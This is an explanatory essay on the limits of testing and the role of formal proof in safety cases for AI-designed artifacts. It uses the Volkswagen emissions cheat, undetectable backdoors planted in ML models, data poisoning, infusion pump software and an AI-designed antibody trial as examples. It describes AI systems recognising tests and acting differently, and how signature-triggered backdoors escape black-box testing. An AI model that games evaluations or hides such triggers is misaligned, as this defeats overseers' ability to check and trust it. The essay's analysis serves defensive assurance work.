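A bad design can pass a test by luck or because its maker built it to pass. One test can't show which happened. Repeating the test removes most of the lucky designs but none of those built to pass.

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 designs, of which 500 are good, 480 are ordinary bad designs, and 20 are bad designs built to pass the laboratory's test. The test passes 90 per cent of good designs and 5 per cent of ordinary bad ones, and its errors are independent.

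| Tests passed | Good designs left | Ordinary bad designs left | Designs built to pass left | Share of remaining designs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 480 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 450 | 24 | 20 | 9% |
| 2 | 405 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 365 | 0 | 20 | 5% |

The third test removes about 40 good designs and only one bad one. A good design passes 90 per cent of the time and a design built to pass always does, so each pass multiplies the odds that a design is good, rather than built to pass, by 0.9.

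A maker may design something to meet a standard only when it is being measured because that is cheaper, without wanting to hurt anyone. People can also fit a design to a test by accident, through adaptive overfitting, but a maker who knows the test and sets out to pass it can fit the design much more precisely.

### Faults outside the test

The argument that a passed test may be worth little has three steps:

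1. A test covers only some of the conditions in which people will use the artifact.
2. A maker who knows which conditions the test covers can build something that works well in those and badly in others.
3. Such an artifact passes as reliably as a good one, so a pass is almost no evidence about the other conditions.

By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 per cent. This estimate assumes that the test conditions are a random sample of the conditions in use. If the maker knew all 300 test conditions in advance, the artifact could have been designed to pass in those and still fail in every other condition.

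Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems themselves. Testing can't easily rule out that a system detects features found only in tests and behaves differently when it does. Current AI models sometimes recognise that people are testing them. A molecule or a bridge can't recognise a test, but an AI system that designed it may know how people will test it, since many standard tests are public.

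A proof that covers every case in the model does not depend on the maker's intentions. Suppose a regulator demands a proof that a car's software keeps the exhaust controls on whenever the engine is warm. If the software ever turns them off while the engine is warm, whether by mistake or fraud, no valid proof exists. So Dalrymple and colleagues can leave open how the AI system was produced.

The maker can still put a fault outside the model, for example in the exhaust pipe. The maker can also exploit a bad specification. If it required low emissions only during the official test, a car that polluted the rest of the time would satisfy it, and the proof would still be valid.

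### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a car may emit. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected this test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it.

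According to the agency's 2015 notice of violation, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. On rollers, a car can cover several miles while the steering wheel hardly moves.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. The team drove three cars fitted with portable instruments on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). A state laboratory also ran the official test on two of the cars.

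| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official test | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 50% of the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | about 37% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | – | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the mountains |

The official test starts with a cold engine, which normally pollutes more than a warm one. The road tests used warm engines, so the cars should have polluted less on the road.

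The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. Car B also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. On flat stretches, with cruise control at 120 kilometres an hour, it stayed below the limit, so it would have passed a road test limited to those stretches.

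Thompson and colleagues found a gap between laboratory and road emissions, and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they had tested. The EPA and California's regulator then investigated and uncovered the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

By then, Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the funding for the road tests at about $69,000.

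Regulators could have run the official test repeatedly without finding anything. The road tests worked because they measured the cars in conditions that the software did not recognize as a test.

Carmakers can also legally tailor cars to a test. ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal software from loopholes that let manufacturers obey the letter of a rule but not its purpose. It also found that emissions on the road had not fallen in line with official results. A regulator who looks only for fraud will therefore miss the legal loopholes.

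### A fault that testing cannot find

Volkswagen's cars polluted during ordinary driving, so anyone who measured their emissions on the road could notice. A machine-learning model can have a fault that appears in far fewer situations.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company to build a model for deciding on loans. The bank checks the model on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a secret way to get any application approved by slightly changing unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell these changes to applicants.

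The paper proves that a maker can put such a fault into any model, and that no efficient tester can find it by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. "Efficient" here means the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find the fault by testing.

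In a simpler version from the paper, the fault responds only to a secret pattern of 100 bits, so a random input has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of triggering it. A tester trying a billion random inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years on average to find the fault.

The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and they would not exist if P equalled NP.

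In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses do not undermine the theorem, which needs only one secure signature scheme. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The theorem also assumes that the tester sees only the model's outputs. Someone who inspects the model's internals may well find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the fault stays hidden even from someone who can see every number in the model. That result covers only certain simple networks and depends on more specific assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to a class of deeper networks with a restricted structure.

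An attacker who can only tamper with training data has much less power than one who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers faults that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same training. But the defender first needs examples that trigger the fault, and having the model does not guarantee finding them.

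### Removing a fault without finding it

People can sometimes remove a hidden fault without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and gives the example of a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong.

Suppose the program works with the numbers 0 to 99 and starts again from 0 after 99. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 after wrapping round. The program then adds 77 and 65 to get 42, the right answer.

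If each of the three steps is right 85 per cent of the time, the whole calculation is right about 61 per cent of the time. The user can repeat it 101 times with different random numbers and take the most common answer, which will be right at least 99 per cent of the time. This works even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

The method needs answers with a simple mathematical structure, so that people can work out one answer from several others. For example, the 2024 paper proves that versions of the method work when the true answers are close to a linear function. Nobody knows of such a structure for toxicity, so a chemist can't work out whether one drug is safe by testing random others.

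The bank could instead ask the company to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. This is not enough if the company also chooses the random numbers used in training, because it can hide the fault in those numbers, as in the stronger result. Such a proof is also little use to a bank that hired the company for its expertise and so has no training program to specify.

### Do these problems apply to drugs and bridges?

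A loan model accepts an enormous number of inputs and can contain a signature check, while a steel beam or a small molecule has no room for one. This is a good reason to prefer simple artifacts, and to worry more about software, chips and AI models than about alloys. But even a simple molecule with no hidden mechanism can pass a trial and cause harm that appears only after the trial ends.

Another reassurance is that physical effects are hard to predict, even for the maker. Drug companies try to make drugs that help patients, and most still fail in Phase 2. A designer who wanted a drug to look safe for a year and cause harm in the fifth year would need to understand the body better than those companies do.

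I find this argument convincing for today's drugs, but it weakens as AI improves. A system that could predict a drug's effects well enough to make most trials succeed could also predict which harms a trial would miss. This protection would therefore be disappearing just when people had the strongest reason to rely on the system's designs.

### What testers can do

Testers can make the rule of three apply again by choosing conditions at random. If a fault appears in only one condition in a million, 300 random tests have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, but ordinary users would also rarely encounter it. Random testing therefore protects well against frequent harm, but not against faults that someone can trigger on purpose, as the loan applicants could, or faults that would be catastrophic even once.

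Testers also can't sample conditions that they can't create. No trial can include patients who have already taken a new drug for 20 years.

Keeping the test conditions secret makes it harder to build an artifact around them. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software, and officials said they would not tell carmakers what the new tests were. A maker who can submit many versions can gradually learn about secret conditions from the results, as happens with a reused test set, so testers should reveal only whether each version passed.

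Keeping the details of a test secret also helps little if the test is easy to recognise. A car on rollers is in an unusual situation whatever speeds the tester chooses, so testers need conditions that resemble ordinary use, as the road tests did.

Finally, people can ask several AI systems for designs that meet the same specification, have a separate company manufacture them, and pay a third party to run the tests. The designer then can't supply a specially prepared sample, and a hidden fault in one system's design may not appear in the others.

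This works only to the extent that the makers are independent. Two copies of one AI system are not, and systems trained on similar data may share faults, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If two designs behave differently, testers know that at least one needs a closer look, but similar behavior doesn't rule out a shared fault.

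## How does a safety case built on experiments differ from one built on proof?

Many patients recovering from surgery get painkillers from an infusion pump, a machine that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. Before a hospital uses a new pump with a new drug, someone has to show that both are safe. An AI system might have written the pump's software and designed the drug. Engineers can prove some properties of the software, but only experiments can show what the drug does to people.

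The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that companies submit their evidence as a safety case with three elements. A *claim* is a statement about the pump, such as that it stops when an alarm sounds. *Evidence* can include test data, analysis and expert opinion. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. The FDA accepts "deterministic, probabilistic, or qualitative" arguments, so an argument can rest on deduction, on a sample of results or on judgement.

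### A pump and a drug

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and companies carried out 87 recalls, according to *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011). Software defects were among the most common problems.

*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) describes how a team from the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA developed software for a pump that lets patients press a button for an extra dose of painkiller. The team started with the FDA's diagram of how such software should behave, which has more than 50 states, such as "infusing" and "paused", and more than 100 transitions between them. They translated the diagram by hand into a form that could be read by a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach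 and reports any path that breaks a rule.

One rule was that the pump must never give an extra dose during its start-up checks, and another was that it must sound an alarm if it is paused for too long. The model satisfied all 20 rules that the team checked. A second program turned the model into code, and the team wrote more code by hand to connect it to a real pump. They then tested the pump, for example by pausing it for longer than the limit to check that the alarm sounded.

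*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) uses this kind of evidence in a partial safety case for infusion pumps. The case's top claim is that the pump immediately stops giving the drug when an alarm goes off, for instance because the dose has passed a limit.

The drug in this comparison is GB-0669, an antibody against the virus that causes Covid-19 and one of the first AI-designed protein drugs to be given to people. *First-in-human study of a novel half-life extended monoclonal antibody* (De Alwis, Borriello and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which healthy volunteers in five groups each received a single infusion. The dose was 100 milligrams in the first group and 2,400 milligrams in the last. The antibody was given to 36 people and a placebo to 15, and every side effect that the researchers linked to the treatment was mild.

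| Step in the safety case | Pump software | Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which dangers to check | Engineers list hazards (judgement) | Researchers decide what to measure in volunteers (judgement) |
| Set a dose limit | Doctors use earlier trials of the painkiller (sampling) | Researchers extrapolate from animals and cells (judgement) |
| Check the claim | A model checker explores every state (deduction) | 36 volunteers take the drug (sampling) |
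| Match the evidence to the product | Engineers test a real pump (sampling) | Chemists analyse each batch (sampling) |
| Match the test to ordinary use | Nurses program the pump correctly (judgement) | Patients respond as healthy volunteers did (judgement) |

The two cases differ most in the middle row. The model checker covered every state of the pump model, so there is no untested state that could break one of the 20 rules. By the rule of three, the antibody trial does not rule out serious reactions in up to about 8 per cent of people. Only ten people received the highest dose, so the limit for that dose is about 26 per cent.

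In the pump's safety case, Kim and colleagues proved only 20 of the 97 safety requirements on the FDA's list. Another 23 needed a more detailed model. A further 31, such as the rule that every log entry must carry a date and time, did not suit formal logic, but the team could check them on the finished pump. The last 23 were either vague, such as the requirement that interruptions to the flow at low rates "should be minimal", or concerned the pump's surroundings.

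AI could probably now extend the model to cover many of the 23 requirements that needed more detail, but it can't prove that an interruption is minimal until someone decides how long a minimal interruption can be.

The team also changed one requirement so that they could prove it. The original requirement was that the start-up checks finish within a set time. The model did not include the details of those checks, so the team instead proved that the pump raises an alarm if the checks overrun. This is a sensible substitute, but someone had to judge that it was good enough.

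Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* that proof makes the remaining doubts visible, because engineers can list each unproved property and untested assumption in the safety file. Testing alone leaves no record of the situations that nobody examined. Some of the paper's contributors work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such proofs. Their argument is only partly right, because a danger that nobody thought of will be missing from the safety file even when engineers use proof. To address this, the FDA recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, but that argument also rests on judgement.

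### How many harmful candidates get through?

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 drug candidates, of which 10 per cent are harmful. A safety test passes 5 per cent of the harmful ones and 90 per cent of the safe ones. The odds rule gives the share of harmful candidates among those that pass, and the table shows how this share depends on what else people know about the tests.

| Testing | Harmful candidates that pass | Safe candidates that pass | Harmful share |
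|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| One test | 500 | 81,000 | 0.6% |
| Two independent tests | 25 | 72,900 | 0.03% |
| Two tests that always agree | 500 | 81,000 | 0.6% |
| One test, with candidates shaped so that half the harmful ones pass | 5,000 | 81,000 | 5.8% |

As with the protein tests, a second test helps only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests miss the same harmful candidates and the second rejects a tenth of the safe ones at random, the share of harmful candidates among those that pass rises slightly, to 0.7 per cent.

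In the last row, the test and the base rate are the same as before, but the harmful share is almost ten times as high. Adaptive overfitting can cause this without anyone intending it. Anyone who cites a 5 per cent error rate in a safety case therefore has to state who measured it and on which candidates. A rate measured on older drugs may be far too low for drugs from a system that has adapted to the test.

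Now suppose the 100,000 candidates are pump programs, and people accept only those with a valid proof that they meet the specification. If the specification covers every danger, no harmful program gets through, however the AI system shaped them. But suppose 5 per cent of the harmful programs are dangerous in a way the specification doesn't cover. Those 500 can pass along with the 90,000 safe ones, so about 0.6 per cent of the accepted programs would again be harmful. A second proof checker would not remove any of them, because the fault is in the specification.

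Testing the programs on a real pump might remove the 500 harmful ones, since a test can reveal dangers that nobody wrote down. If the test catches 95 per cent of them and passes 90 per cent of the safe programs, the harmful share of the programs that pass falls to about 0.03 per cent. This is a strong reason to combine proof with tests, because a proof and an experiment are less likely to miss the same dangers than two similar experiments are.

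### What makes up for the errors that remain

Doctors accept drugs from a process that sometimes passes harmful ones, and they limit the damage from each mistake. Suppose 0.6 per cent of the drugs that pass laboratory tests are harmful, and a harmful drug injures one user in ten within a day. If a company gave every drug that passed straight to a million people, it would injure about 600 people per drug on average.

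The company could instead treat 30 people, then 300, then a million, and stop at the first injury. A harmful drug has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through the first 30 people without an injury, and almost no chance of getting through the next 300, so the average falls to about one injury for every 40 drugs. Even if shaping raised the harmful share to 5.8 per cent, the average would be about one injury for every four drugs, compared with 5,800 injuries per drug without the stages.

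If the injuries appear only after all three stages are over, the average is 600 per drug again.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* requires researchers running early trials to state in advance the starting dose, the largest step between doses, the highest exposure and the results that would make them stop. If a group's results meet a stopping rule, the researchers may only try a lower dose. The agency also says that a slow infusion may be better than a quick injection, because doctors can stop an infusion partway through.

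Doctors can't remove a dose of GB-0669 once they have given it, and half of it is still in the body after about 70 days. This is useful for a drug that should protect people for months, but a drawback if it turns out to be harmful. De Alwis and colleagues planned to follow their volunteers for 43 weeks, by which time about 5 per cent of the dose would remain. A short-acting drug would leave the body sooner if doctors had to stop treatment.

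Malhotra and colleagues describe turning the rules that engineers have proved into small programs that run beside the main software and report any violation. These monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof, such as how often a sensor sends a reading.

A monitor is useful only if something safe can happen when it raises the alarm. A painkiller pump can usually stop safely, but an artificial heart can't. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where switching off the controller at speed would be dangerous. They want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state.

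### A case that expires

A proof about a model stays valid for ever, but the model may stop matching the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong in each period, a guarantee that people have proved for *n* periods holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

If *ε* is one in 10,000 per day, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent over a month, 96 per cent over a year and 69 per cent over ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has successfully verified it again. Renewing the approval should include checking that the model still fits the world, which requires measurement.

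A case built on experiments should also state when it expires. The antibody GB-0669 binds to a part of the virus that all variants had in common when De Alwis and colleagues wrote, so they expected the antibody to keep working as the virus evolved. A safety case for relying on it should lapse if a new variant changes that part. Similarly, the FDA recommends that companies keep a pump's safety case up to date throughout its life, and its reviewers compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use.

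A safety case usually takes less work to update after a change if it rests on proof. When software changes, engineers have to redo only the proofs that the change breaks. If chemists alter an antibody, they have to argue that the new molecule is similar enough for the old trial results to apply, or test it in people again.

### Proving the limits and testing the rest

Nobody in the GB-0669 trial received more than 2,400 milligrams. Engineers could try to prove that a pump's software never delivers more than this in one infusion. The proof would help keep patients within the range the trial covered, but it would not show that 2,400 milligrams is safe.

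The *Singapore Consensus* (Song et al.) distinguishes *verification* ("did I build the system right?") from *validation* ("did I build the right system?"). Proof is a powerful tool for verification, but validation depends on what people need and how they behave, so it requires experiments and judgement.

For example, suppose a nurse programs the pump for a bag containing 10 milligrams of drug per millilitre, but the bag really contains 50. The patient gets five times the intended dose, although the software stayed within its limit throughout. The FDA lists this mistake among the hazards that companies should address. It also warns that if a pump is much higher than the patient, gravity can pull the drug through the line without the motor. Engineers have to watch nurses use the pump to find out how often they make such mistakes, and check the tubing on a bench.

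Aircraft makers divide the work in a similar way. According to Malhotra and colleagues, engineers analysed every possible run of the flight control software on the Airbus A340 and A380 and showed that it was free of arithmetic and memory faults. That analysis doesn't cover whether the aircraft handles well in a crosswind, which has to be checked with simulators and test pilots.

Proof can replace some tests. The developers of the software for the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro proved its logic correct instead of testing its parts separately, and they report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Before the launch of the space probe Deep Space 1, formal analysis found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed, but faults of the same kind later suspended the probe's operations in flight.

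### Can tests alone give high assurance?

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing is not enough, at least for the most capable AI systems. They think a powerful AI is especially unlikely to be used in conditions like those of its tests, because using it will itself create new situations. People may also try to make the system fail, and they may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Repeating the tests for each new system is also expensive, whereas people could reuse a good specification and verifier.

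Medicine and engineering are the main evidence that a safety case can do without proof. Nobody has proved that medicines are safe, but doctors rely on them because of staged trials and reports from patients. Nobody has proved that a whole airliner is safe either, and passengers rely on safety margins, test flights, maintenance and accident investigations. The FDA's guidance on pumps does not require a formal proof, even though a faulty pump can kill.

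This record is good, but it depends on conditions that do not always hold. Staged testing works when early failures are visible and small enough to survive, so that people can correct the mistake before many others are exposed. The harm from rofecoxib was hard to see because it looked like ordinary heart disease. A dangerous virus could cause a catastrophe the first time it escaped.

The two sides also partly agree, because Dalrymple and colleagues want research on the whole range of methods, including cheap tests. Their argument for proof is strongest when a system's behaviour is too varied to sample and people have a specification and a model good enough to replace the samples.

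Which side is right about a particular artifact depends mostly on how quickly harm appears, whether people can undo it, and how bad the worst case is.

| Artifact | When harm appears | Can people undo it? | Worst case | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein for laboratory use | Within days | Yes, by discarding it | Wasted experiments | One or two tests |
| Painkiller for short-term use | Mostly within weeks | Often, by stopping | Injuries among early users | Staged trials and monitoring |
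| Pump software | Within minutes | Only if someone notices in time | The same fatal fault in every pump | Proof of the dose limits, then tests |
| Drug that people take for decades | After years | Often not | Injuries among millions of users | Trials and long follow-up, with doubt remaining |
| Gene drive | Perhaps after years | Probably not | Lasting damage to wild populations | Neither tests nor proof is enough yet |

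The defenders of staged testing are right about the laboratory protein and the painkiller, because a proof would add little even if someone could produce one. But Dalrymple and colleagues are right about the pump software, since engineers can state the dose limits exactly and tests can't cover every sequence of button presses.

They are also right that tests can't give high assurance that the drug people take for decades is safe, but they have no proof to offer instead. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the number of users small for longer, though some patients who would have benefited would have to wait. The gene drive is a harder case, because even a small release could cause widespread harm.

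Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different design. For example, instead of a gene drive, researchers can release sterile male mosquitoes, which mate without producing offspring, so the effect fades soon after the releases stop. This costs more, since people have to keep breeding and releasing the insects, but a mistake lasts for weeks instead of spreading through the species.
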